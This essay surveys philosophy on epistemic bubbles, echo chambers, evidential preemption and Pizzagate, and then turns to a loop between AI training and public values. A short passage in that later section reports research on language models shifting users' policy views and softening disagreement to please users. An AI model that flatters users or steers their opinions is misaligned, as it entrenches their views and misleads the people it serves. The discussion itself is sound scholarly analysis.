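# Epistemic bubbles, echo chambers and self-sealing belief systems, and how AI and public values could close on each other

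## How a community can stop hearing or trusting outside evidence

Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers are social arrangements in which a group can no longer make use of outside evidence ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). The two have different causes and seem to need different remedies, so philosophers who study how people learn from one another have reason to distinguish them. In everyday speech, people use the terms interchangeably, mostly about social media feeds.

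A group can close itself off by judging outsiders with standards it took from insiders. Companies train chatbots partly on what the public writes and on which answers people prefer, and the same public then reads the chatbots' answers. Whether a public and its AI systems could close themselves off together in this way, about values as well as facts, is an open question.

### Voices left out and voices discredited

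The standard definitions come from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. An epistemic bubble is a network of sources with "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". Some relevant voices are missing, though people inside the network may have nothing against them. Nguyen imagines a social circle made up only of professors of aesthetics, all intelligent and reliable. They would keep him informed about opera and ballet, but he might never hear that his country was sliding into fascism. People choose friends they like, tend to like people similar to themselves, and then rely on those friends for news. Search engines and feeds that adapt to each user add another filter, which many users cannot correct for because they don't know it is there.

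Members of an echo chamber may hear outside voices clearly but distrust them. Drawing on a study of American conservative media by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust non-members. The community creates this gap by attributing faults such as dishonesty or malice to outsiders and by inflating the standing of insiders. Membership also requires agreement with certain core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders and trusting insiders. The people members trust most will therefore tell them not to trust outsiders.

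A community can stop both hearing and trusting outside evidence, to varying degrees. Nguyen's *Escape the echo chamber*, a shorter version of his argument for general readers, lists the two in order in its subtitle: "First you don't hear other views. Then you can't trust them." The definitions don't require that order, and an echo chamber can exist where information flows freely.

Several social scientists have tracked what people read online and concluded that the worry about bubbles and echo chambers is overblown. James Nelson and James Webster, for example, found that liberals and conservatives visit the same media sites and spend comparable amounts of time on them. Nguyen replies that such findings are evidence only against bubbles, since someone can read a newspaper every morning and believe none of it. He is right, but for the same reason traffic data cannot confirm an echo chamber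 either. That would require measuring trust, and his own empirical support rests largely on Jamieson and Cappella's study, which was already a decade old when he wrote.

### Why exposure can fail or backfire

People in an epistemic bubble are missing outside evidence but have no prior reason to dismiss it, so meeting an outsider can be enough to fix the problem. It may not always be enough, because people can find it hard to learn from an honest outsider even when they don't distrust that person. *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* adds that people inside a bubble share many assumptions about how to interpret each other, and that outsiders are less likely to share them.

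For echo chambers, Nguyen expects exposure to outside evidence to be useless or worse, and he illustrates why with a toy case. A cult leader teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control the mind of every human outside the group, and that the ghosts will make outsiders deny this and call the group a cult. When an outsider says that there are no ghosts, the followers are unmoved because they expected the denial. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this technique evidential preemption, which means telling people in advance what opponents will say so that hearing it later has less effect. The denial also fulfills the leader's prediction, which seems to the followers a reason to trust him more.

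Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Outsiders would be just as likely to deny that ghosts exist if ghosts controlled them as if there were no ghosts. Their denial therefore favours neither hypothesis, and it shouldn't change what a follower believes. Followers who become more convinced of the leader's view because he predicted the denial are making a mistake, since his prediction was almost certain to come true whether or not he was right about the ghosts.

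Almost all evidence reaches people through a chain of trust, so giving an echo chamber's members "neutral" facts does not get around their distrust of outsiders. Nguyen points out that his own belief in climate change rests on journalists, who rely on scientific credentials, and that the climatologists rely in turn on statisticians and programmers. His remedy for an echo chamber is therefore to repair trust between members and outsiders. His main example is Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed him to lead the movement. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black then spent years rebuilding his view of the world. This is a single, successful case, and Nguyen leaves how to cultivate such trust reliably to future research.

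### Weighing and dismissing

The ghost doctrine is a self-sealing belief system, meaning that it supplies its own reasons for discounting evidence against it. One person can hold such beliefs alone, whereas an echo chamber is a community. In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, M. Giulia Napolitano defines conspiracy theories as beliefs in a conspiracy that people hold in a way that is immune to counter-evidence, and she argues that they are always irrational. She grants in the abstract that anyone who believes in a conspiracy should expect some planted evidence, but denies that this could justify resisting all counter-evidence.

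Some resistance to outside evidence is sensible, though. A physicist whose reading contradicts a well-supported theory will check the instrument first. If reporters had believed the official denials about Watergate, they would have dropped a true story. Few real people may be "self-sealing" if the term means totally immune to evidence, but nearly everyone is if it only means stubborn.

People dismiss evidence, rather than weigh it, when they discount it for disagreeing with them instead of judging it by its content and its source's track record. A rough test is whether they would still have discounted the same source if it had agreed with them. Nguyen insists that distrust can be perfectly proper. An anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise, for example, would have had good reason to believe that most people were corrupt and out to undermine the truth. The problem in an echo chamber is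 that members discredit outsiders simply for being outsiders.

The difference can be very hard to see from the inside. Nguyen describes a teenager who grows up in an echo chamber and then investigates the wider world energetically, in a way that looks conscientious, but vets each new expert against background beliefs that the chamber supplied. The flaw is that the teenager's conclusions depend on the order of the evidence. The philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that what a body of evidence makes it reasonable to believe should not depend on which part a person met first, yet the same teenager with a broader early education would probably have found the chamber's views absurd. Nguyen describes a drastic way out, which is to suspend all one's background beliefs and start again, giving every source an initial hearing. He doubts that members will often see any reason to try it.

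### Four points at which outside evidence can fail

Outside evidence can fail to change a mind at any of four points.

1. It never arrives. This is the bubble. Nobody has rejected anything, and exposure is the natural remedy.
2. It arrives, but people distrust its source. This is the echo chamber if the distrust comes from the disagreement, and sound judgement if the source has earned it.
3. Agreement that people have counted more than once outweighs it. Nguyen borrows an image from Wittgenstein, of someone who leafs through a stack of identical newspapers and grows surer of the headline with each copy. Selection has the same effect as copying. Someone who assembles a circle of advisers because they all favour the Paleo diet learns almost nothing from their agreement about the Paleo diet, even if each of them arrived at it independently. He calls this bootstrapped corroboration.
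4. It arrives, and people do not recognise it as evidence. They may lack the assumptions needed to interpret it, or they may disagree about which methods settle the question at all, which philosophers call deep disagreement.

The third point needs a qualification, because agreement among people who rely on each other is sometimes strong evidence. Most scientists have not analysed the climate data themselves, but they had good reasons for choosing which specialists to trust, so the number of them who agree is still some evidence. A conspiracy theorist who claims that all climate scientists repeat a single source makes the opposite mistake, treating independent witnesses as copies and giving them too little weight.

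### What can count against a value

These four points are easiest to picture with facts, where a prediction fails or a car does not start. There can also be evidence against values, of at least three kinds. One is harm to the people a value affects. Another is inconsistency, when someone's principles lead to opposite judgments about cases they cannot tell apart. A third is an objection that the holder, after reflection, finds better than their own argument.

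Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* gives everyday examples of all three. A man who knows his jokes have unintentionally hurt people asks a friend with better judgement about race whether his Halloween costume is offensive, and changes it. Someone who worries that her moral intuitions are incoherent has a friend who can explain better than she can why they differ from case to case. A student's adviser keeps producing arguments that the student comes to accept, which gives the student grounds for thinking the adviser is the better judge.

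But each of these people needs some moral judgement to benefit. The man, for example, has to care that he hurt someone. Nguyen describes this difficulty with the term "cognitive island", meaning a field in which only an expert can tell who the experts are. Most fields are not cognitive islands. Anyone can test an axe-thrower by pointing at a target and seeing whether the axe hits it. Hardly anyone can check a particle physicist directly, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and a layman can see whether a reactor works. A cognitive island has no test that outsiders can judge and no link to a field that has one. Nguyen thinks morality is one of the most likely examples, though he does not argue the case at length. He quotes Sarah McGrath's remark that ethics has "no analogue to an eye exam" to show whose moral vision is faulty.

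Nguyen rejects the extreme conclusion that moral advice is therefore useless, since people with partly sound judgement can use it to find better judges. But they choose advisers using the judgement they already have. Someone with fair judgement will tend to choose good advisers, while a member of the Ku Klux Klan will choose bad ones, who make his judgement worse. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, which can form without a demagogue or laziness. Trusting everybody equally doesn't easily solve the problem either. He reports Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, in which agents open to all influences did well only if the confident ones also tended to be right. Otherwise, the views that were already entrenched prevailed.

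Weighing a group's views is also harder to distinguish from dismissing them on moral questions than on factual ones. Nguyen says that if a group supports conversion therapy, that alone is enough for him to discredit it on any social or moral topic. Others can check a group's record of factual errors, but he can judge its moral record only by his own values, as his opponents can only by theirs. He could still avoid plain dismissal by listening when the people he has discredited point to a harm or a contradiction.

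### The loop between AI and public values

An AI system's alignment target is the set of values, preferences or rules that developers train it to serve. Developers take much of that target from the public, and the system's answers may in turn change what the public thinks.

1. People supply the material. They write the text from which a model first learns, they rate its answers, and some take part in consultations about how it should behave.
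2. Developers train a model on that material.
3. The model's answers reach people, some of whom shift their views.
4. Those people write, rate and answer consultations again, and developers train the next model on the result.

Evidence can be lost early in the cycle. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that language models reflect the values that predominate in their training data, so a minority's objection may have little influence on them. In consultations, people often contribute slogans such as "Family Values", and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that a system that cannot tell a slogan from the value behind it can be captured by whoever controls the framing.

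There is decent evidence that AI answers can change people's views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model measurably shifted participants' views on policy. A model that repeatedly softens disagreement to avoid upsetting its user also reinforces that user's views and leaves them unopposed, a risk that *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compares to the echo chambers of social media.

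Suppose a developer surveys the public and finds that it endorses the current model's values. If the model's earlier answers helped produce that endorsement, part of the agreement only repeats the model's own output and should count for less, as a second copy of the same newspaper would.

Nobody has yet observed the whole cycle in the field. The best evidence on its parts concerns rival models with different audiences. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The team then trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback, one copy from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90%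 Republican. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12% of the time for one model family, 21% for another and 41% for a third. In every run, the average gap followed party lines. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, and with gentler training the two families the team retested differed on under 4% of questions. Törnberg and colleagues used a simulation to study how sorting and training feed each other over time, and Tomašev and colleagues' account of assistants that adapt to their users is also a mathematical model.

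In a single run with a small model, Törnberg and colleagues found that pooling the feedback of both parties largely stopped the copies from drifting apart, with disagreement falling from 32% of questions to 4%. Pooling addresses a public that splits between models, but it would do much less about a whole public and one shared model that drift together, because everyone in the pool would already have been talking to the same system.

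## How talk radio and Pizzagate taught audiences to distrust outsiders

Nguyen based his definition of an echo chamber on a single empirical study, Jamieson and Cappella's *Echo Chamber* (2008). They examined three American outlets: Rush Limbaugh's radio programme, Fox News and the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*. Limbaugh's programme went national in 1988 and had become the country's most popular political talk show. They argued that the three outlets worked as one conservative media establishment. Hosts and editors shared arguments, evidence and vocabulary, and their audiences could follow politics from inside what the book calls a "self-protective enclave".

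### What the hosts told their audiences

Jamieson and Cappella looked at more than a decade of output and found that all three outlets argued that the mainstream press was liberal, treated conservatives unfairly and so did not deserve their trust. The hosts supported this with a steady supply of examples, which listeners could use whenever someone challenged their beliefs.

After Senator Trent Lott seemed to endorse the segregationist past of Senator Strom Thurmond, Limbaugh called Lott's remarks "utterly indefensible" but added that a double standard was at work. The other conservative outlets also accused the mainstream press of hypocrisy, though Jamieson and Cappella note that these outlets used mainstream reports when it suited them. A listener could learn accurately what Lott had said and still come away with one more reason to distrust the journalists who covered it.

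Nguyen picks out two more techniques from the book. Limbaugh developed a private language of new jargon and familiar words with altered meanings, which made his followers feel more separate from everyone else. (Nguyen's example is "SJWs", short for "social justice warriors".) He also had a ready explanation for each opposing view, and it usually attacked the honesty of the people who held the view as well as the view itself. The attack on their honesty probably matters more. Someone who hears that a newspaper is wrong about taxes may still believe its reports about a war, but someone who hears that its reporters lie to help liberals has a reason to doubt everything they report.

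Distrusting the press would be sensible if it were biased, so it matters whether the charge was true. Jamieson and Cappella cite a meta-analysis of 59 studies of media bias, which found none in newspapers and only insignificant amounts in news magazines and on television. They also cite evidence that the more people discuss media bias, the more they believe in it, whichever party the news favours at the time. The general charge therefore looks weak, but none of these studies tested the hosts' narrower complaint about a double standard.

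As Jamieson and Cappella finished their book, the Republican primary let them test their prediction that the outlets would turn on any serious Republican candidate who strayed from Ronald Reagan's kind of conservatism. Late in 2007, Mike Huckabee, who had raised taxes as governor of Arkansas, surged in the Iowa polls. Limbaugh found "a lot of liberalism" in him, a *Journal* writer criticised his record on taxes, and a Fox moderator asked whether he wanted to be a "big government Republican president".

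This confirmed the prediction about the hosts, but not the prediction that their audiences would follow them. Huckabee won the Iowa caucuses anyway. The party then nominated John McCain, although Limbaugh had said that nominating either man would destroy it. Many Republican voters never listened to Limbaugh, so these results are weak evidence about his most devoted followers, but they suggest that his influence over the party had limits.

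### Whether audiences came to distrust outsiders

The evidence about audiences comes mainly from surveys. In 2004, Limbaugh's listeners and Fox viewers had distorted ideas of where the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, stood on the issues. They were also more likely than people of similar ideology and education outside those audiences to accept Republican campaign messages and reject Democratic ones. Limbaugh may have changed his listeners' minds, or people who already thought this way may have tuned in. Jamieson and Cappella acknowledge that surveys can't separate these explanations. They say their experiments often support the view that the message itself had an effect, but don't rule out self-selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Appendix to Chapter 13*, which accompanies their book, describes a 1996 experiment on how attitudes polarised after exposure to political talk radio.

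In the surveys, people who watched CNN or listened to National Public Radio held distorted views of Republican positions, and they too tended to reject Republican claims and accept Democratic ones. These outlets may have taught their audiences to distrust the other side, but a simpler possibility is that partisans everywhere hold on to claims that favour their party. An audience's resistance to opposing claims is therefore weak evidence that anyone taught it to distrust outsiders.

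Research on what people read online seems to challenge this account. Besides Nelson and Webster's finding about shared media sites, Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao reported in 2016 that social media seem to increase people's exposure to news from across the political divide. Nguyen objects that Nelson and Webster wrongly attribute to Jamieson and Cappella the claim that partisans seek out only media that share their politics.

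He seems to be right about this. Jamieson and Cappella deny that Limbaugh's listeners boycotted other media. His listeners had once followed mainstream broadcast and cable news more closely than other people of similar education and income. By 2004 they were moving towards Fox, but Jamieson and Cappella call this "a tendency, not a mass exodus". They argue that conservative audiences mostly took from mainstream news whatever fitted their existing views. Someone can therefore read a news site every day and notice only examples of its bias.

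Nguyen's reply defends the idea of an echo chamber against the exposure data, but it risks making the idea impossible to disprove. If members avoid outside news, they look isolated. If they read a lot of it, Nguyen says this should strengthen the chamber, because the right doctrine will turn exposure into further loyalty. It would count against the hypothesis if heavy listeners believed mainstream reports about as readily as other conservatives did, or changed their minds as often when such a report contradicted them.

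The exposure studies did not measure whether outlets discredited outsiders or whether audiences trusted outsiders less as a result. For outlets other than the three in the 2008 book, Nguyen mostly gives examples of the discrediting messages. He calls Breitbart and Alex Jones's Infowars clear extensions of the same echo chamber, and he quotes a Breitbart article that accuses mainstream outlets of defaming the site to hold back a competitor. The article is a plain attempt to discredit outsiders, but he has no data on whether it made Breitbart's readers trust other outlets less.

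### Pizzagate, from the rumour to the paid actor

Nguyen's most vivid example of how an echo chamber can deal with a single piece of evidence is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory he recounts from 2016 press reports. It came out of a right-wing Reddit forum whose members believed that a pizza restaurant called Comet Ping Pong was the site of a child sex trafficking ring belonging to a liberal conspiracy that involved Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. They also believed that this conspiracy had total control of the mainstream media and would stage fake events to discredit the right.

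Edgar Welch, a member of the forum, decided to investigate. He forced his way into the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no child slaves, and surrendered to the police.

Welch was about as good a witness as the forum could have had. He had shared its suspicions, had looked inside the building, and had a strong reason to want to find the children after committing a serious crime to get in. If members had judged his report by its content and by how he knew it, they would have become much less confident. Instead, they took his statement that there was no trafficking ring as evidence that he was a paid actor, because they already believed that the conspirators staged events and this one made the right look bad. They concluded that the cabal was real and powerful.

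If Welch had said he found children, the forum would presumably not have accused him of acting. Members discounted him because of what he reported, and they began treating him as an outsider once he disagreed, though he had been one of them. In Nguyen's account, belonging to an echo chamber requires agreeing with its core beliefs, so a member who returns with contrary evidence risks losing the standing that would have made others listen.

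Welch belonged to the same forum but responded differently, accepting what he saw in the restaurant. This fits Nguyen's view that people must take nearly all evidence on trust, except what they gather themselves. The forum's beliefs gave members a reason to reject anyone's testimony, but Welch had seen the restaurant himself. Nguyen's account does not make clear how much of the wider story Welch gave up. Nguyen also writes about the forum as though its members all agreed, but anyone who quietly stopped believing after Welch's arrest may have stopped posting, leaving reporters little to quote.

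### Telling people in advance what opponents will say

Begby's idea of evidential preemption partly explains how members had come to expect someone like Welch. Begby (2021) argues in *Evidential Preemption* that if I am justified in believing what a speaker tells me, I am also justified in assuming that she based her view on a fair sample of the evidence. She can then add that I will soon hear apparent evidence against her view, and that it is misleading or she has already taken it into account. If I trust her, I seem to have a reason to change my mind very little when I hear that evidence.

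Politicians and pundits often bring up an opponent's argument before the opponent can make it. One of Begby's examples comes from the television host Bill O'Reilly, who told his audience in 2015 that wages had fallen under President Obama. O'Reilly said Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing people and the high cost of doing business. He gave no argument against the recession explanation.

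Begby calls the manipulative use of this technique "epistemic grooming", but he doesn't condemn every use. A doctor might warn new parents that they will come across alarming stories about vaccines, and explain that researchers have already looked into them. Parents can't review the medical literature themselves, so the warning could save them from a bad mistake. Begby thinks preemption can be an important way to guide people through evidence too complex for them to assess alone.

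Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, accepts that these warnings often persuade people but denies that the warning itself gives anyone a reason to discount later evidence. In his example, you ask a stranger the time. If she says it is 2 PM, you will believe her. If she also warns you that other people may say 4 PM, you should trust her less than if she had told you only the time, because you have just learned that other people disagree.

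Disagreement about the time is odd, and Begby expects preemption to work best on political and moral questions, where people assume their opponents have motives to mislead. Butzer therefore changes the question to whether the US Supreme Court was right to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. If a random passer-by says others will defend the decision but she thinks it was wrong, I should still listen to the next person who defends it. If a professor of constitutional law says the same thing, I might reasonably ignore most people who disagree with her. But I could have ignored them without the warning, because her expertise outweighs their opinions. If she warns me that other professors of constitutional law will disagree, that gives me a reason to doubt her.

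According to Butzer, a warning mostly changes when a listener should take a disagreement into account. Someone who learns from O'Reilly that Obama has a different explanation should allow for it immediately, so hearing Obama give that explanation a week later should make little difference. Begby thinks the warning has neutralised the evidence, whereas Butzer thinks a reasonable listener has already counted it.

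The philosopher Thomas Kelly has a related objection. Suppose two experts, Smith and Jones, disagree, each is ready to preempt the other by warning me against the other's testimony, and a coin toss decides which of them I meet first. It would be irrational for me to side with Smith because of the coin. Begby agrees about this case, but he offers another in which I have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. Smith tells me his view and warns me that Jones's contrary testimony will be unreliable. Without that warning, Begby says, I might have had to lower my confidence when I met Jones, who seems sincere and credible.

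Butzer answers that I still learn from Smith that someone who seems sincere and credible disagrees, and that I should allow for this at once. That is correct, but in Begby's example Smith also tells me that Jones is unreliable. This is a claim about Jones's record, and it is evidence if Smith knows Jones well. Begby himself distinguishes between neutralising evidence in advance and discrediting its source, and Butzer's paper deals only with neutralising. It seems most plausible to me that merely predicting disagreement gives a hearer no reason to discount it, while a warning about a source deserves as much weight as the speaker's grounds for it.

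Limbaugh and the Pizzagate forum relied on warnings about sources. Butzer's objection does not apply to such warnings, but listeners still have to ask what grounds the speaker has for them. The 59 studies gave little support to Limbaugh's general charge against the press, and the forum had no evidence that Welch was an actor. Forum members also accused Welch only after he had spoken. Begby allows for this reversed order, in which a speaker answers contrary testimony with "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?" That reply can be fair when the listener already knows something about the witness, but what people knew about Welch gave them reason to believe him.

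### Theories that predict missing evidence

Some theories have an effect similar to a speaker's preemption because of what they claim about the world. In *On Epistemic Black Holes*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2023) use the title phrase for belief systems that posit intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection and sabotage any investigation into their existence. A believer should then expect to find no evidence for the theory, and even to find evidence against it. Unfounded conspiracy theories are their most obvious examples, though not the only ones. They count such beliefs among the irrational systems with "immunizing strategies", or built-in defences against criticism.

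Pizzagate fits the description well. An empty restaurant did not trouble believers, because they thought a skilled conspiracy would have moved the children. Articles debunking the story didn't trouble them either, because they thought a conspiracy that controlled the press would produce such articles.

Boudry and Hofhuis argue that a theory protected in this way becomes arbitrary. If a hidden trafficking ring would leave behind an empty building, then every empty building in the city fits the theory equally well. Someone could accuse the restaurant next door, or accuse Republicans of running the ring and framing Clinton, and explain away the missing evidence in the same way. Believers have no good reason to prefer their version to these rivals.

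Many philosophers doubt that this is a special fault of conspiracy theories. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) argues against particularism, the view that each conspiracy theory should be evaluated on its own merits, but describes it as the dominant position among philosophers. Particularists point out that a determined believer can rescue any theory. A scientist with an awkward result can blame an assumption about the equipment, samples or records instead of the hypothesis. Astronomers did something similar when they kept Newton's theory and explained the strange orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune.

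Rescuing a theory with new assumptions can still be unreasonable, because each one may make the whole theory less probable. Particularists also use this point against the argument about arbitrary rivals. Two theories can both be compatible with an empty restaurant while one of them needs far more unlikely assumptions, so the evidence as a whole does not support them equally. The same reasoning lets a particularist reject Pizzagate without any general rule about conspiracy theories. To keep their belief, Pizzagate believers had to suppose that someone had agreed to storm a restaurant with a rifle, and to be arrested for it, as a performance. In other cases, suspecting a cover-up does not require such unlikely assumptions. After Frederic Whitehurst exposed misconduct in the FBI's crime laboratory in the 1990s, a defendant who questioned its results was no longer making a far-fetched claim.

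Boudry proposes a limit to this tolerance. He thinks people should regard a conspiracy hypothesis as unfounded once it can survive only by making the conspirators superhumanly intelligent and powerful. Total control of the mainstream media would seem to require such powers. Particularists answer that many theories called conspiracy theories need no such powers, and that someone has to examine the details to find out which ones do.

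They also object that *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* bases its picture of believers as immune to counter-evidence largely on the frustrating experience of arguing with them. Believers find their opponents just as frustrating, and some believers do change their minds, as the experiments with a debunking chatbot discussed later suggest.

The dispute over whether conspiracy theories are irrational is partly about words. If a conspiracy theory is by definition a belief that nothing could shake, then all conspiracy theories are irrational, but many theories that people call by that name don't qualify. Thorpe and Kallestrup conclude in *Genuine Generalism* that the current dispute is merely verbal, since each side is right given what it means by the term, though they go on to defend a more substantial version of it. Both sides should still agree about the Pizzagate forum.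 Many respectable theories can absorb counter-evidence, as Pizzagate did. The forum's members went wrong in what they were willing to assume about Welch to explain away the evidence.

### Whether an echo chamber can be a good one

If resistance to evidence is sometimes reasonable in a theory, it may sometimes be reasonable in a community. Carey and Ventham, in *There is no fresh air*, argue that echo chambers are everywhere and that people could hardly get anything done without them. They collect four features from existing definitions: a social setting in which people exchange information, a core belief that separates insiders from outsiders, repetition that strengthens the belief, and, following Nguyen, some process that gives insiders too much credibility and outsiders too little. That process need not be intentional. In their running example, Mary gets her news from friends who support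 the same local party. The friends praise articles they like and make excuses for people who post articles they dislike, without meaning to manipulate anybody.

This description could cover many groups. Doctors trust other doctors about medicine far more than they trust faith healers, and they require new members to hold certain beliefs, including reasons for distrusting faith healers. Nguyen's list of suspected echo chambers includes CrossFit, particular diets, philosophies of child-rearing and some academic subdisciplines. Even his anti-Nazi in 1930s Germany, if joined by a few friends, would have belonged to a group with a shared core belief and a deep distrust of outsiders.

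Nguyen answers that members of an echo chamber discredit outsiders whatever their actual worth, though he leaves this out of his formal definition. Doctors would not count as an echo chamber as long as a faith healer with good trial results could change their minds. This makes the concept narrower and more useful, but also harder to apply, because an observer has to know both that a group distrusts its critics and whether the critics deserve it.

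The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues instead that the trouble with a bad echo chamber is its content, not its closed structure. In her view, someone who gets all their news from Fox goes wrong because the opinions are false. Pizzagate can also illustrate this side of the argument. Someone who knows the theory is false but listens to the best case for it might come to believe it or suspend judgement, and either way they would lose a true belief. If they reject it, they gain no new true belief. Jeremy Fantl goes further and says that people should want to live in echo chambers that lead them to the truth.

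Lackey also responds to the worry that members of a closed group merely repeat one another. She argues that most people who share a story vouch for it, watch for reasons to doubt it, and have some idea of how reliable its source is. Their agreement is therefore some evidence for the story, unlike the agreement of a guru's followers. This argument is weaker for a group such as the Pizzagate forum, where members may be vigilant but have learned from one another what to be suspicious of.

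Sheeks (2022), in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, uses "bubble" for any enclosed group in which dissenting views are absent or ignored, and treats echo chambers as a special kind. She grants that a bubble could in principle contain only truths, but asks whether anyone could be justified in believing that their own does. To check, members would have to ask why they accept its opinions and reject the alternatives, which means taking the alternatives seriously and so leaving the bubble. People who joined by luck would also have to look outside, because they would need to compare their group with others.

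Checking a group from the outside before joining doesn't solve the problem for long. Sheeks imagines a group that accepts human-caused climate change and ignores those who deny it. Later, its members also start saying that everyone in rural Southern Appalachia is an uneducated bigot. Someone who joined because the group was right about the climate couldn't notice this error without stepping outside the group again. Sheeks concludes that people who find themselves in a bubble should always try to escape.

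Sheeks's argument is very good against the advice to stay in a closed group because the group's beliefs are true. Every member of the Pizzagate forum could have followed that advice in good conscience. But her conclusion may be too strong, because she seems to ask for a guarantee that a group will stay reliable, and people rarely have one for anything. Somebody who looked carefully at the dissenting views last year, and has seen no sign of change since, might reasonably rely on the group for a while before looking again. Sheeks concedes that a bubble could be good at a given moment but denies that this justifies staying in it over time.

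On her account, leaving takes more than a change of reading habits. A person has to get news from a different kind of source, or talk to people who do. Getting news from a source, in her sense, includes generally believing it until something proves it wrong. A Limbaugh listener who watched CNN every evening to collect examples of its bias would not have left, and neither would a member of the Pizzagate forum who read every newspaper report about Welch and believed none of them.

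## Simulated scientists who trust colleagues who agree with them

Limbaugh's listeners heard reasons every day to distrust the press. Distrust can also grow without anyone teaching it, because a surprising report is evidence about how reliable its source is as well as about the thing reported. If a colleague tells you that the café where you had breakfast this morning burned down last year, you will doubt the colleague.

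### One report, two conclusions

Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical account of how to revise beliefs. You give each possibility a probability. When a report arrives, you multiply each probability by the chance of getting that report if the possibility were true, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose Ann thinks a claim, H, is 80% likely. She gives a source a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one guesses, so it is right half the time. The source reports that H is false.

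| Possibility | Ann's starting probability | Chance of this report | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, source reliable | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| H true, source guessing | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| H false, source reliable | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| H false, source guessing | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.38. The two rows in which H is true add up to 0.24, so Ann's belief in H falls from 0.8 to 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. The two rows in which the source is reliable add up to 0.13, so her trust in the source falls from 0.5 to 0.13/0.38, or 0.34. Ben also starts with a trust of 0.5, but his belief in H is only 0.2. The same report lowers his belief to 0.10 and raises his trust to 0.60. Both have moved towards the source's view of H, but they now differ in how much they trust the source.

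People seem to reason roughly like these simulated scientists. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found experimental support for a model in which people revise their view of a source according to how likely its claim seemed to them.

Ann's distrust doesn't stop her from changing her mind. If the source makes five fresh checks of H and reports against it each time, it is unlikely to be guessing. Her belief in H drops to 0.17 and her trust in the source recovers to 0.79.

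Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, work out the general case for sources that either never err or answer at random. A single report from such a source moves everyone's belief in the claim the same way, though it can raise one person's trust in the source and lower another's. Two conflicting reports can drive people's beliefs in the claim apart, but only if they trust the two sources differently. In one example, two jurors start with beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25 in a claim, and each puts more trust in the source that will support their side. After the same pair of reports, the first juror's belief rises to about 0.87 and the second's falls to about 0.20. Ann and Ben trusted their source equally until it told them something, which shows how such a difference in trust can arise.

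### The arithmetic of preemption

The results change if Ann suspects the source of lying. If unreliable sources assert the opposite of the truth 90% of the time, and she gives this source a 40% chance of being reliable, the same report against H raises her belief in H from 0.8 to 0.85.

However often the source denies H, Ann's belief in H climbs only to 0.86 and stays there. The reports would be exactly the same whether H is true and the source misleads or H is false and the source is reliable. These two possibilities started with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.08, and repeated denials can't change that six-to-one ratio.

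Ann needs an independent check to tell whether H is false or the source is misleading her. If she runs her own test of H, which she knows to be right 90% of the time, and it comes out against H, her belief in H falls from 0.86 to 0.4 and her trust in the source rises to 0.6. She could also ask the source a question she already knows the answer to, which works as long as a source that misleads about one thing misleads about others. On moral questions there may be no such check, if Nguyen is right that morality is a cognitive island. Two groups that each think the other is corrupt could then listen to each other indefinitely without either changing its mind.

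The same sums clarify the dispute between Begby and Butzer about warnings. If a friend tells Ann, correctly, that the earlier source that may only be guessing is going to deny H, her belief should drop at once to 0.63, as Butzer argued, and stay there when the denial comes. If the friend also gives her good reason to think the source is almost certainly guessing, so that her trust in it is 0.1, the denial will only lower her belief from 0.8 to 0.77. If the friend convinces her the source is probably a liar, the denial will make her more confident in H.

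If a probable liar's denial supports H, his agreement must count against it, so Ann's belief should fall from 0.8 to 0.74 if he says that H is true. Her belief would be 0.85 after a denial and 0.74 after agreement, and these average exactly 0.8 when weighted by how likely she thinks each report is. No Bayesian can expect every possible report from a source to make her surer. Members of the Pizzagate forum became surer when Welch found no children, and would presumably have become surer if he had found some, so they were not reasoning like Ann.

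### Scientists who share all their data

Ann and Ben had only one source, but the scientists simulated in *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) see everyone's data. They also have the same goals and report their data honestly, yet their communities can still split into permanent camps.

The real-world example is Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Most physicians doubt that it persists after a short course of antibiotics, and point to randomised trials in which longer courses did not help. A minority who treat "chronic Lyme" point to studies in which animals still tested positive after intensive treatment. Both sides seem to want patients to get better and read the same articles, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think industry money has corrupted the majority.

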